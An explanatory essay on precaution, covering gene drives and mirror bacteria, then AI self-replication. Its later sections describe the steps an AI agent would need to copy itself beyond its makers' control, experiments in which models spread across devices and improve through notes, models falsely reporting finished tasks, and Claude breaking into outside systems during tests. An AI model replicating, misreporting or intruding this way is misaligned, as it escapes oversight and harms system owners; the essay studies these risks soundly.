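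Governments have so far preferred case-by-case decisions on gene drives to a ban. In November 2018, 196 countries at a United Nations biodiversity conference in Egypt declined to impose a moratorium that some of them wanted. They agreed instead that experimental releases should go ahead only after a scientifically sound risk assessment, and that organisations should obtain the free, prior and informed consent of communities that might be affected. Grens reported that some people read the agreement as permission to proceed and others as a restriction. In 2024, parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity's biosafety protocol welcomed voluntary guidance on assessing the risks of gene drives.

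The Third World Network, an advocacy group critical of synthetic biology, complained that negotiators in Nairobi left large parts of a draft decision on the technology unresolved in August 2026. That October, governments meeting in Armenia adopted decisions on synthetic biology and on assessing the risks of modified organisms, according to the Convention on Biological Diversity's *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026).

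## What has precaution meant for mirror bacteria?

In December 2024, 38 scientists asked that nobody build mirror bacteria, even in a sealed laboratory. This would stop the work much earlier than with malaria gene drives, which researchers build before deciding whether to release them.

Many molecules come in left-handed and right-handed forms that are mirror images of each other, a property called chirality. Both forms contain the same atoms joined in the same order, but they fit differently into other molecules, as a left glove doesn't fit a right hand. People can taste left-handed glucose, for example, but their bodies can't use it. All known life has the same handedness. With a few exceptions, its proteins consist of left-handed amino acids, and its DNA and RNA contain right-handed sugars. Nobody knows why life uses these forms.

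A mirror bacterium would have all of these molecules reversed. With suitable food and no other organisms around, it should live just as well as its ordinary counterpart, because the chemistry works equally well both ways. Neither could evolve into the other, because evolution proceeds in small steps and all of a cell's interlocking molecules would have to reverse at once.

No mirror bacterium exists. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) repeats the 38 scientists' estimate that the ability to create one is at least a decade away. Noema's *The Doomsday Organism* says most experts estimate one to three decades. These estimates may be too long. In 2026, researchers at the University of Minnesota reported SpudCell, an artificial cell that can copy its genome, grow and divide for a few generations. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating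 it*, by organisers of a conference on the subject, notes that SpudCell is neither a mirror cell nor truly alive, but says there may still be less time than people believed, partly because powerful AI could speed up the research.

### Four links

*Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) appeared in *Science* alongside a 299-page technical report. It describes a four-step catastrophe story in which an escaped mirror bacterium finds enough to eat, immune systems fail to stop it, few natural enemies kill it, and it spreads through much of the living world.

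The first link has good experimental support. Many ordinary bacteria can grow on nutrients that have no handedness, which occur in soil, fresh water and animals' bodies. These nutrients are identical to their mirror images, so mirror versions of the same bacteria should be able to live on them too. But mirror bacteria couldn't use most sugars and other foods that ordinary bacteria prefer. Andrew Ellington, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas, expects them to be at a "gross competitive disadvantage" and to survive poorly, according to Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*. Cooper and Sweere (2026), in *Microbial Primer*, accept that mirror bacteria would probably grow more slowly, and say nobody knows whether the many unfamiliar substances in a natural environment would poison them.

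The experimental evidence about immunity comes from isolated mirror molecules. Before the immune system can mount a full response to a protein, it has to cut the protein into pieces and display them. Experiments show that mirror proteins resist this cutting and don't reliably provoke antibodies. Cooper and Sweere add evidence from people born with a defect in one part of the immune system. Two such defects cause severe infections from early life and kill at least 40% of patients despite aggressive treatment. A mirror bacterium would probably evade more of the immune system than either defect disables.

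Extending findings about single molecules to a whole bacterium is an inference, and some evidence counts against it. The anthrax bacterium has a coat of right-handed amino acids, and a vaccine containing this material produced antibodies that helped immune cells engulf the bacteria. Imperiale and Casadevall (2026), in *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma*, conclude that mammals would not be completely defenceless, but say they would not want to rely on this response. Immune cells also swallow latex beads and asbestos fibres without recognising them, and attack what they swallow with reactive oxygen, which damages molecules of either handedness. How much these remaining defences would achieve depends on how the parts of the immune system are connected, because a working part can make up for a broken one if it acts independently, but not if it needs the broken one's signal.

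Reversal might also make infection harder. Ordinary pathogens use specialised proteins to stick to tissue, invade it and damage it, and mirror versions of these proteins would probably not fit the host's molecules. British government advisers have made the same point, according to kz24.news' *Опасность зеркальной жизни*. Cooper and Sweere agree that the proteins would fail but doubt that a mirror bacterium would need them. Bacteria regularly get through small breaks in the skin and gut, and the immune system clears them away. If it could not clear mirror bacteria, even slow growth might kill the host. Their reply works only if the immune failure is broad, which is the least certain part of the argument.

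The best-supported claim about natural enemies is that phages, the viruses that cause most bacterial deaths, couldn't reproduce in mirror bacteria. A phage reproduces by getting a bacterium to read the phage's genes, and a mirror bacterium couldn't read them. The evidence that mirror bacteria would also escape the single-celled predators that eat bacteria is weaker. In one experiment, mirror DNA was still detectable in pond water after a year, while ordinary DNA lasted only a day. This shows that natural enzymes break down mirror DNA poorly, but not whether a predator could kill a whole mirror cell.

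The prediction of worldwide spread is almost entirely inference, because it depends on how the other three links combine. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ordinary bacteria in a pond divide once a day on average and die at the same rate, so their population is stable. A mirror version, short of food, divides only 0.3 times a day. If enemies cause most deaths and it escapes them, its death rate might be 0.1 a day. Its population would then grow by 0.2 a day, doubling about every three and a half days. But if drying, cold and starvation cause most deaths, its death rate might be 0.4 a day, and it would die out. Nobody has measured how fast a mirror bacterium would divide or die, so Ellington's objection and the 38 scientists' fear are both consistent with what biologists know.

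Biologists can compare a mirror bacterium to invasive species, such as cane toads in Australia, but they mostly study the invaders that succeeded. Participants raised this survivorship bias at a US National Academies workshop in September 2025. According to the Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), the microbiologist Karl Thompson said that significant evidence needed to assess the threat was missing.

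A sceptic can't multiply the probabilities of the four links as if they were independent, because the reversed molecules would cause both the failed immunity and the lack of enemies. The same reversal that protects the bacterium would also leave it short of food, which is its main weakness.

The *Science* paper "cannot rule out" lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. The technical report's summary, reprinted in *Planetary Protection & Biosafety*, goes further and calls it "plausible, even likely" that sufficiently robust mirror bacteria could spread unchecked and infect an unprecedented range of hosts. The first statement is easy to defend because no experiment excludes the outcome. Ellington disputes the second, which is a judgement about likelihood.

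### Who has to prove what

Adamala and colleagues put the burden of proof on anyone who wants to create mirror life. They think nobody should create it or fund attempts to do so without compelling evidence that it would not pose extraordinary dangers. In the 1970s, biologists accepted weakened bacteria as a way to continue recombinant DNA research, but Adamala and colleagues oppose creating even weakened mirror bacteria.

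One reason for precaution is that containment sometimes fails. Cooper and Sweere cite a study that found about 70 cases worldwide between 1975 and 2016 in which human actions exposed people to high-risk pathogens, mostly by accident. Making a mirror bacterium depend on an artificial nutrient should stop most escaped cells from surviving, but somebody could deliberately remove that safeguard or use the published methods to make a version without it. John Glass, a synthetic biologist and one of the 38, told Noema that he could imagine a drug company promising to keep its mirror life safely contained.

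The other reason is that nobody has found an adequate defence. A few existing antibiotics should still work on mirror bacteria, and chemists could make mirror versions of others. But antibiotics usually depend partly on the patient's immune system, and nobody could treat every wild plant and animal. *Computational Perspectives on Amoxicillin and Staphylococcus Aureus in Mirror Life* is slightly more permissive, arguing that scientists should not go further until they have developed effective containment. Until then, the two positions differ little in practice.

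Several of the 38 had wanted to make mirror cells themselves. At a 2019 workshop to find ideas for the US National Science Foundation to fund, researchers settled on mirror bacteria. In Stephen Ornes's article *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, Glass recalls that everybody thought the idea was cool. Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* reports that the foundation awarded $3 million that year to "design, construct, and safely deploy synthetic mirror cells". Kate Adamala, the *Science* paper's first author, was one of the grant's four lead researchers.

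*Opening remarks* (Smith, 2025) quotes a 1992 letter in *Science* that said mirror life would have "built-in immunity to attack" from normal life and urged its makers to consider this before starting. But no one thoroughly assessed the danger for three decades. In 2019 Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, began paying for biosecurity research, including work on mirror life, by Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

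In *A Firebreak for Mirror Life*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, Adamala explains why she changed her mind. She had been working on one small part of a large problem and lacked the expertise to judge what a mirror cell might do to ecosystems or human health. When specialists in those fields presented their evidence, neither she nor they could think of a reliable safeguard. She considers it lucky that anyone noticed the danger in time.

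People who give up their own research goal have no obvious interest in exaggerating its dangers, which is a reason to trust their sincerity. It doesn't show that they are right about immunology or ecology, which are outside many of their fields. The later assessments are also less independent than their number suggests. Cooper was one of the 38, and Sweere works for the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a non-profit that eleven of the 38 advise. The fund also asked the National Academies to hold their workshop. Imperiale and Casadevall, who were not among the 38, reached a similar conclusion using a test they had designed for research on dangerous viruses, but they took much of their evidence about the danger from the *Science* paper.

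The rule also leaves "compelling evidence" undefined. Alta Charo, a law professor who spoke at the workshop, warned that a moratorium without criteria for ending it is effectively a prohibition. Her example was a 2015 summit on editing human genes, whose organisers advised waiting for a "societal consensus" without saying what would count as one. If the supporters of a moratorium on mirror life mean it to be provisional, they should say which findings would change their minds.

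### Testing without making one

The most direct way to test whether a mirror bacterium would survive outdoors or infect animals is to make one, which would create the hazard being tested. Homeland Security News Wire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* summarises a July 2026 report in which RAND, an American research institute, warns that containment might become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeds.

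Researchers therefore have to study parts of mirror bacteria and analogues of them. They can expose immune cells, small laboratory-grown tissues or animals to mirror proteins, which cannot reproduce. They can also grow ordinary bacteria on mirror nutrients. By symmetry, an ordinary bacterium faces the same difficulty with mirror food as a mirror bacterium would with ordinary food, so researchers can use its growth to judge how serious the food shortage would be. This method works less well for a whole ecosystem, because nobody can supply mirror versions of all the predators, competitors and hosts.

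Symmetry also helps predict how poisons would affect mirror bacteria. The limited studies so far suggest that mirror molecules harm ordinary bacteria only at concentrations higher than those in nature. If so, ordinary molecules would harm mirror bacteria only at similarly high concentrations, though nobody has tested the mixtures that occur in real soil.

These methods can weaken the catastrophe story more easily than they can confirm it. If immune cells from many different animals readily destroyed particles made of mirror molecules, the second link would look much weaker, but if the cells ignored them, the other links would still be uncertain. Researchers may therefore be able to get at least some of the evidence the 38 scientists asked for without making a mirror organism.

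The results of 2025 and 2026 are modest. *Molecular Dynamics Simulations Demonstrate Reduced Antibiotic Affinity to Mirror Bacterial Targets* supports the claim that many existing drugs would work poorly against mirror bacteria, but it doesn't address whether the bacteria could survive or spread. In October 2026, *Circularly polarized luminescence as a contingency assay for ‘mirror life’ bio-hazards* proposed a way to detect mirror life from the light that molecules give off. Adamala and colleagues support research on detection and immune responses, as long as it doesn't involve making mirror bacteria or their key components.

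Particle physicists could point to cosmic rays as a natural version of their experiment, but biologists have no such comparison for mirror bacteria, because evolution could not have produced them from ordinary life. Imperiale and Casadevall mention a remote possibility that mirror microbes arose separately when life began and have gone unnoticed because biologists cannot grow about 99% of microbes in the laboratory. If so, other organisms may already cope with them, and the danger would be smaller. There is no evidence that such microbes exist, but searching for them would be harmless and could be very informative.

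### Where to draw the line

Almost everyone in the debate wants to keep studying mirror molecules, and most want to stop before creating a mirror organism. They disagree about where in between to stop.

A ban on the complete organism would be the easiest to define and would restrict the least research. Adamala and colleagues would also prevent anyone from making a complete mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins. Other scientists would draw the line at a mirror ribosome. Ribosomes build a cell's proteins, and ordinary ones cannot build mirror proteins. A mirror ribosome could therefore make useful mirror proteins that are now hard to produce in quantity, but it would also be an important part of a mirror cell. Ellington, who doubts that mirror bacteria would thrive, told the National Academies workshop that the ribosome might be a red line. Others there thought large technical obstacles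 might remain even after someone made one.

*Building Decision Points Into Research’s Slipperiest Slopes* (Evans, Callender and colleagues, 2025), published in *Issues in Science and Technology*, proposed points at which scientists would stop to deliberate. A RAND physical scientist replied in the same journal that this would work only for people who follow the rules. The scientist argued that somebody who wanted to cause a catastrophe could not do the long and expensive basic research alone, but might manage the last part if legitimate laboratories had done the rest. The limit on research should therefore be a wide "firebreak", in the scientist's view, even if that means giving up some useful science.

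An invented example shows what the width is worth. Suppose a malicious group has a one in ten chance of managing each difficult step by itself. If legitimate research stops one step short of a mirror organism, the group has a 10% chance of finishing. If it stops three steps short, the chance is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1%

Progress elsewhere in biology can weaken the protection the limits provide by making the remaining steps easier. If better tools raised the chance of completing each step to one half, the group would have a 12.5% chance of completing the same three steps. Adamala and colleagues therefore recommend reviewing the limits regularly.

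A limit on research that is set too early or worded vaguely would also do harm. Charo recalled that some bans on human cloning in the 1990s also covered ordinary laboratory work, and that bans on fetal tissue research in the 1970s often covered embryos because legislators had defined a fetus as starting at the fertilised egg. A law against "mirror biology" could similarly stop work on medicines. RAND's *Mirror life research trajectories* notes that there is still no established way to decide which research to restrict and which to watch.

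In The Straits Times, the conference organisers suggest that scrutiny should increase as research gets closer to creating a mirror organism. This approach would protect early research better than a single cutoff, but it requires people who can recognise when separate, harmless-looking projects could be combined to make one. Adamala's account of her own work suggests that the researchers themselves may not notice.

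### From a warning to rules

In February 2025, fifty years after the recombinant DNA meeting at Asilomar, scientists met there again. The meeting produced an appeal about the risks from mirror life, and conferences in Manchester and Paris followed. By the time of the National Academies workshop that September, UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee had drafted a call for a precautionary international moratorium on creating mirror cells. Charo pointed out that nobody could enforce a moratorium. *A New Social Compact to Grapple with Mirror Life* (2025), from a workshop at the University of Kent, reported in October that even experts were deeply uncertain about the risks, but that participants agreed rules should come before the technology.

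In questions and answers published on 5 February 2026, the WHO described catastrophic harm as plausible and saw few benefits from mirror life beyond satisfying curiosity and technical ambition. In March the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board called the risks "extraordinarily high" and recommended a global forum to develop rules. In a July report, RAND urged the United States to work with China and other scientific powers, since any one country could endanger them all. It advised against secrecy, which would make rivals suspect each other of building a weapon. In September the National University of Singapore co-hosted a two-day conference to develop recommendations.

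The United States went beyond recommendations in July 2026. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) prohibits federal funding for experiments that make biological agents more dangerous, and expressly includes the creation of mirror organisms. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its current federal funding and access to new life-science grants for up to five years. The policy is dated 20 July, though Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, gives the release date as 28 July. Funding agencies had 120 days, until mid-November, to issue detailed guidance.

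For other research, the policy requires scientists to judge whether a harmful outcome has more than a trivial likelihood, excluding outcomes that experts consider possible but highly unlikely. Because the policy names mirror organisms, it largely avoids arguments about how likely they are to cause harm. It does not prohibit privately funded work, and it allows purely computational research. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese article on the policy, noted in September that no government had yet banned mirror life by law and that scientists were divided over a ban.

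A second American measure followed on 5 November. Federally funded researchers must buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it, from approved suppliers who check their customers and screen orders for dangerous sequences (王, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*). The government will phase in the rules over 340 days. They are a useful precaution against known pathogens, but mirror DNA would be a concern because of its handedness, whatever its sequence. Adamala and colleagues had suggested considering a system to monitor purchases of mirror DNA and its building blocks.

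### Why restraint costs little

The main practical use proposed for mirror bacteria is making mirror molecules in quantity. Natural enzymes break these molecules down slowly, so a drug built from them can last longer in the body. But chemists can already make many of them without mirror organisms. Etelcalcetide, a drug for dialysis patients with overactive parathyroid glands, consists almost entirely of right-handed amino acids, and more than 20 approved medicines contain at least one such amino acid.

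A ban on mirror bacteria therefore costs only what they would add to these other methods. Suppose mirror molecules would eventually save 100,000 lives, and that without bacteria to make them cheaply, a tenth of that benefit would be lost. If a ban removed the whole danger of a disaster that would kill eight billion people, it would be worth its price at any probability above

10,000 ÷ 8,000,000,000 ≈ one in 800,000

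If the ban also covered mirror molecules, all 100,000 lives would be lost and the threshold would be ten times as high, which is a good reason to keep the ban narrow. Imperiale and Casadevall reach a similar conclusion without numbers. The first question in their test is whether an experiment is needed to protect humanity from a significant threat. Mirror organisms fail this test because there are safer ways to make the useful molecules.

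Some researchers expect larger benefits. *Mirror life at the crossroads* reports on symposia in Japan where Professor Aoki argued that access to mirror forms would in effect double the range of biological molecules available for new drugs and materials, including mirror silk. Aoki also presented estimates of the economic value and said that creating mirror life would greatly speed up the research. *The promise and peril of mirror bacteria* notes that the debate has mostly been about the dangers. These are fair reasons to count the benefits carefully, but most of the benefits cited come from mirror molecules, and only the faster research would require a mirror organism.

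The timing of the researchers' moratorium also helped. Mint's *AI has gotten away without the self-restraints that scientists employ* lists five conditions that let it hold: the researchers agreed that the harm would be uncontainable, they were few enough to coordinate, the leading ones were willing to give up their own work, no company had invested in the dangerous capability, and no state had made its position depend on developing it first. Most of these conditions could change. For example, a company that had spent heavily on a mirror ribosome would have a strong reason to argue that the next step was safe.

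Rules can also make investment easier. In the 1970s, the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, imposed strict rules on recombinant DNA research. According to the University of Kent, the biotechnology company Biogen chose Cambridge for a pilot plant because those rules gave it stability. Clear limits on mirror organisms could similarly reassure companies that want to develop mirror molecules. However, if chemists fail to find cheap ways to make large mirror proteins, mirror cells will become more tempting, and the restriction will mean giving up more than it does now.

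## What has precaution meant for AI that could copy itself?

Biologists can still decide never to make the first mirror bacterium, but it is too late to make that choice about self-copying programs. The Morris worm spread across the internet in 1988, and criminals have released many other worms since. Those worms could do only what their programmers had written into them. An AI that copied itself might work out how to get into machines its makers had never seen, and try something else when an approach failed.

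The AI discussed here is a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Most of it consists of weights, billions of numbers that developers set by training the model on text. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Developers call a model an agent when they let it issue commands to a computer and work through a long task by itself.

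In the catastrophe story, an AI agent rents or breaks into computers that nobody meant it to use. It installs a copy of itself, and the copy does the same. The copies keep running and improve their methods while people try to remove them, and there is no central machine to switch off. The result might be no worse than a persistent source of spam, or the copies might control so many computers that hospitals and banks could no longer rely on theirs.

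### Showing that a model cannot do it

The most direct answer to the story would be to show that existing models can't carry it out. The UK government's AI Security Institute built *RepliBench* (2025) to test whether they can. It adapted a method that engineers use to study accidents, in which they start from the final event and list everything that would have to happen first. In the institute's analysis, a model would have to obtain its own weights, install itself on new machines, acquire money or computing power, and prevent people from regaining control of its machines.

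The researchers divided these abilities into 20 families of tasks, with 86 tasks in all. In one family, the model had to open an account with a company that rents out computers. In another, it had to make a copy of itself that could make a further copy. The researchers ran the tests in a sealed environment that simulated many outside services.

If every one of these abilities is necessary, the conjunction rule gives

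P(the model replicates) ≤ P(it succeeds at the step it finds hardest)

One missing ability is then enough to rule out the story, so testers don't have to examine every way of combining the others. The institute acknowledges that this inability argument doesn't work in reverse, because a model that can do each task separately may still fail to combine them.

The institute tested seven leading models, and none could do everything. The best had a better than even chance of succeeding within ten attempts on 15 of the 20 task families, and on nine when given the hardest versions of the tasks. Models were good at renting computers and handling cryptocurrency. They failed the identity checks completely, and they struggled to set up copies that would keep running or to get past realistic protections around model weights. The institute saw no immediate threat but a clear upward trend.

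Allowing ten attempts is generous. A model that succeeds only 7% of the time will succeed at least once in ten attempts with a probability of

1 − 0.93¹⁰ ≈ 52%

For an inability argument, generosity is the cautious choice, because it exaggerates what the model can do and so makes a failure more convincing.

A model that fails a test may still be able to do the task in other circumstances. Some models reported finishing a task when they had done nothing, and others detected that they were in a simulation and refused to continue. The list of necessary abilities may also be wrong. An agent that takes over other people's devices doesn't need a bank account, so an identity check won't stop it. If its weights are free to download, it doesn't need to steal them either. The models' failures in 2025 therefore blocked some routes to replication but not all.

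Even a correct argument that a model cannot copy itself holds only until somebody trains a better model. The argument from white dwarfs about black holes, by contrast, will be as good in a century as it is today, because gravity won't have changed. In May 2026 the research group Palisade told several models to copy themselves to another computer in a deliberately vulnerable network, and some did, according to Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*.

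Testers can allow for this by leaving a margin. Suppose they repeat their tests every six months, and the success rate on the hardest step doubles every three months. If a model scores 10% today, its successors will score 40% by the next test. To be confident that the rate will still be below 10% then, the testers need a score below 2.5% now.

### The warning of October 2026

On 12 October 2026, Zhou and Freeman, two researchers at Anthropic, published *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*. The paper considered small models that might spread across cheap household devices connected to the internet, such as smart ovens and unbranded television boxes. A model's size is usually given as its number of parameters, which are roughly the same as its weights.

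| Experiment | Result | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Run a model with 26 billion parameters on 15 television boxes costing about $55 each | It ran, at 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) per second | The researchers set it up themselves, so nothing spread |
| Have a model with 9 billion parameters set up AI software on nine types of hardware | It succeeded on eight | This is only one of the necessary steps |
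| Have an agent spread through eight simulated devices | The model GLM-5.2 reached all eight in four of five trials, and seven in the other | The devices were unprotected, and GLM-5.2 was running elsewhere |

The last limitation is the most important. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* reports that GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters and takes up more than a terabyte, far too much for the simulated devices, so it ran on a separate server and installed a much smaller model on each device. No other freely downloadable model in the test could complete the sequence without GLM-5.2's help. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when doing them all in order.

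A replicator of this kind would therefore need a model both small enough for the devices and reliable enough to spread. In October no such model existed yet, as the researchers acknowledged in a passage that La Nouvelle Tribune's *Anthropic alerte sur des IA capables de se copier seules* (2026) quotes in French. They forecast that small models would match GLM-5.2's performance by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate, and that small replicators might be possible soon after.

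Zhou and Freeman expected such a replicator to double its numbers within days. Nairametrics' *Anthropic warns AI could self-replicate on smart TVs, ovens within months* (2026) gives their estimate as one to two days to reach each new host, at about 0.3 tokens per second. At that speed, a model produces only about 26,000 tokens a day for all its planning, commands and corrections. Faster hardware or a model that made fewer mistakes would shorten the time.

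A month earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had made a much bolder forecast. He wrote in an essay of 12 September that within six to 12 months, between March and September 2027, a swarm of AI agents might take over much of the internet through a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers under common control. A slow replicator on television boxes would not fulfil this forecast, though Cyprus Mail's *Anthropic warns of AI models spreading across internet* (2026) and other reports presented the October experiments as filling in its details.

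In early December 2026, neither forecast had reached its date. The October forecast could come true even if nobody could build a working replicator, because it concerns performance in a simplified test that Zhou and Freeman described as an upper bound on real-world success. In April 2024, Amodei said that models might be able to "replicate and survive in the wild" sometime between 2025 and 2028, according to Futurism's *Anthropic CEO Says That by Next Year, AI Models Could Be Able*. His newer forecast falls within that range, so he has not been pushing the date back.

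### Soft targets and interested parties

Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told reporters that running a small model on cheap televisions is not a security crisis. Martin found the technical work interesting but detected "vendor exaggeration". Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in breaking into computer systems, had made a similar complaint about Palisade's tests in May, comparing the test networks to "soft jelly". A company that monitored its network even moderately well would be a harder target. O'Reilly knew of nobody who had made a language model spread this way outside a laboratory.

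Michael Bailey, who has studied worms and botnets at Georgia Tech and elsewhere since the early 2000s, expects self-replicating models to appear but thinks they will be less novel than Anthropic suggests. He co-wrote a study of Mirai, a botnet of routers and cameras that in 2016 made Amazon, PayPal and other sites unreachable for many users. Mirai worked on many kinds of device, but people had to adapt it to each new kind. In Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* (2026), Bailey says AI might do this adaptation and so change the economics of attack and defence. He is not convinced that Anthropic has demonstrated this.

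Bailey also objects to calling the model on the television boxes self-replicating, because it was split across many devices. This is more than a quibble about words. If a model needs all 15 boxes and each has a 5% chance of being unplugged or losing its connection on a given day, the chance that all of them last the day is

0.95¹⁵ ≈ 46%

A replicator that needs a day or two to reach its next host would often break down before it got there. It could keep spare machines, but then every copy would need more machines.

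Other specialists were more worried. Zhengxiong Li, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado Denver, accepted that the conditions were artificial but was troubled by the idea of a worm that could improvise. Jessica Ji, who had put the likelihood somewhere between zero and certainty, thought the possibility was worth considering after three months of revelations about AI agents misbehaving. Chris Canal, whose company EquiStamp evaluates models for AI labs and governments, would have started worrying in the summer of 2027, only slightly later than Anthropic's date.

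Anthropic's commercial interests matter more for some of its claims than for others. Anyone can check the October experiments by buying the same television boxes and downloading the same models. The forecast is harder to check. Canal says Anthropic probably knows things about current research that outsiders don't, which is a reason to listen to its forecasts but also prevents outsiders from judging them.

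### Who should have to prove what

People in this dispute now cite the physicists who feared that a nuclear bomb would ignite the atmosphere. *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence*, a September 2026 essay in Homeland Security News Wire, praises them for taking the idea seriously and then doing the physics. It argues that the severity of an outcome is weak evidence of its probability, and that once extinction is counted as a possible outcome, almost any sacrifice to prevent it starts to look tolerable. Because most people can't test the strongest AI models, the essay argues that experts who warn about them have a special responsibility.

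This is good advice about calculations, but the example also supports the opposite side. In 1942 the physicists building the bomb set out to show that it was safe. An AI company following their example would have to show that its next model could not spread out of control, whereas the essay's title puts the burden of extraordinary evidence on whoever raises the alarm. The physicists were also less disciplined than the essay suggests, since they finished their detailed report a year after the first explosion.

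A second criticism of the alarm, *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, appeared in the Breakthrough Journal in November. The title refers to the slang term for the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe. The two authors have spent much of their careers separating real environmental risks from apocalyptic ones. They advise readers to examine how each disaster would actually happen, and they expect new risks to resemble old ones more than either alarmists or their critics admit. They also reject extinction as the standard for judging AI. A 2025 RAND study ruled out extinction by nuclear war because there are too few warheads, although such a war might kill billions.

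Their advice suits self-copying AI well, because its pathway has only a few steps and researchers can test most of them. Their doubts about whether AI systems have a will of their own matter less here, since the Morris worm spread without one and a model can spread on a person's instructions.

The two authors also point out that every high-profile incident so far involved models in tests designed to push them to their limits, sometimes with standard safeguards switched off. Commercial models may therefore behave differently. But tests can have real victims. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude had broken into the systems of three outside organisations during security tests. Anthropic had found these cases by searching about 141,000 test records, but it missed a fourth from January and then extended the search to about 481 million records. Because a developer can overlook a break-in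 for months, the lack of known incidents outside tests is only modest evidence that there have been none.

Geoffrey Irving, who works on AI safety, argued in *TIME* in October 2026 that the answers may come too late. That is a problem for anyone who wants to wait for strong evidence. If a thorough study takes a year and developers release a new generation of models every four months, the study will describe models that are three generations old. The physicists did not have this problem, because the behavior of nitrogen did not change between 1942 and 1946.

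### Is there a physical limit?

Physicists could rule out a nuclear bomb igniting the atmosphere because very hot air loses energy faster than fusion can supply it, whatever the bomb's design. Nobody has identified a comparable limit for AI that could copy itself. Ordinary computer worms already spread by themselves, but it is not yet known whether a program as flexible as a language model can do so too.

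The obstacle that sceptics mention most often is size. O'Reilly compared sending 100 gigabytes through a company's network for every new victim to walking through a china shop swinging a ball and chain. At an assumed connection speed of 20 megabits per second, the sending times are as follows:

| Model | Size | Time to send |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | More than 1,000 gigabytes | More than four and a half days |
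| O'Reilly's example | 100 gigabytes | 11 hours |
| 26 billion parameters at half a byte each | 13 gigabytes | An hour and a half |

These are serious obstacles for a large model, and Watkins, an expert quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, does not think anything as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos could feasibly replicate today. But the obstacles depend on how much ability developers can fit into a model of a given size, and that has been rising. A sceptic who relies on them is making another inability argument that will hold only for a time.

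A replicator can also spread only to devices it can break into. A recent botnet, Kimwolf, infected more than two million devices, mostly television boxes. If a model needed 15 boxes for each copy, two million would hold about 130,000 copies, each producing roughly 25,000 words a day. Those copies could do plenty of damage, but they would be far from controlling the internet. This limit can change, unlike the amount of living matter available to grey goo. A more capable model could break into better-protected machines, including the powerful processors in data centres, and people can reduce the number of vulnerable devices by securing them.

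### Copies that learn

The agents in the October experiments could leave notes for their successors. As copies of a small model called Qwen3.5-9B read their predecessors' notes, their success rate rose from 45% in the first generation to 84% by the fifth, according to Digital Trends' *Anthropic warns of imminent self-replicating AI*. The model's weights did not change. Biologists would call this Lamarckian inheritance, after the naturalist who believed that animals pass on traits they acquire during their lives.

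An improvement of that size could decide whether a replicator spreads at all. Suppose each copy has time for two attempts at a new host before somebody removes it. At a 45% success rate, it leaves 0.9 successors on average and the line dies out, but at 84% it leaves about 1.7 and the population grows. Anyone who ran a safety test on only the first generation would have wrongly concluded that the fifth could not spread. Unlike a random mutation, a note is written to help, so useful changes may come much sooner than they would in bacteria.

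Designing better AI would be a more ambitious kind of self-modification for AI. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* (2025) quotes a 2023 OpenAI safety document, which warned that the resulting gains "could outstrip our ability to anticipate and react". One estimate based on interviews with AI researchers is that progress could become two to 20 times as fast. At ten times the present speed, five years' worth of progress at today's rate would happen between tests six months apart, and an inability argument would be out of date within weeks.

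In June 2026 Anthropic said that AI systems might be close to building their own successors with little human help, though Scientific American reported that critics were not convinced. By then Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic adopted. Tom's Hardware noted that the company had published its figures a few days after filing to go public.

This kind of progress happens in large data centres that companies own and could switch off. A model running on hijacked television boxes is far too slow to train a successor, but it might not have to, because its operators could replace it with the latest small model a laboratory had released.

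### Precautions so far

Zhou and Freeman recommend stronger default security on household devices, monitoring for large transfers of model files, and allowing internet providers to quarantine infected customers. When one provider quarantined customers whose devices had joined the Mirai botnet, 92% of the infections were gone within 14 days, compared with 74% among customers who received no notice.

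If the removals happened at a steady rate, quarantine halved the number of infections about every 3.8 days. At that rate, the number of copies of a replicator that otherwise doubled every week would shrink, while one that doubled every two days would keep growing, but with a doubling time of about four days. The removal rate might be lower for a replicator that tried to hide, and quarantine works only where providers take part. Still, these precautions, including decent passwords on television boxes, would be worth having even if no AI ever copied itself, because they also work against ordinary botnets.

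Restricting the models themselves is harder. The main AI companies list unaided self-replication among the most serious risks in their safety policies, and several international statements treat it as a red line for AI. Banning the release of self-copying agents would sacrifice almost nothing, much like banning mirror bacteria, but banning models capable of copying themselves would sacrifice a great deal, because the necessary skills, such as setting up servers and moving files between them, are also what customers pay for. The narrower ban would not stop a criminal with a capable model, and nobody can recall a model whose weights thousands of people have downloaded.

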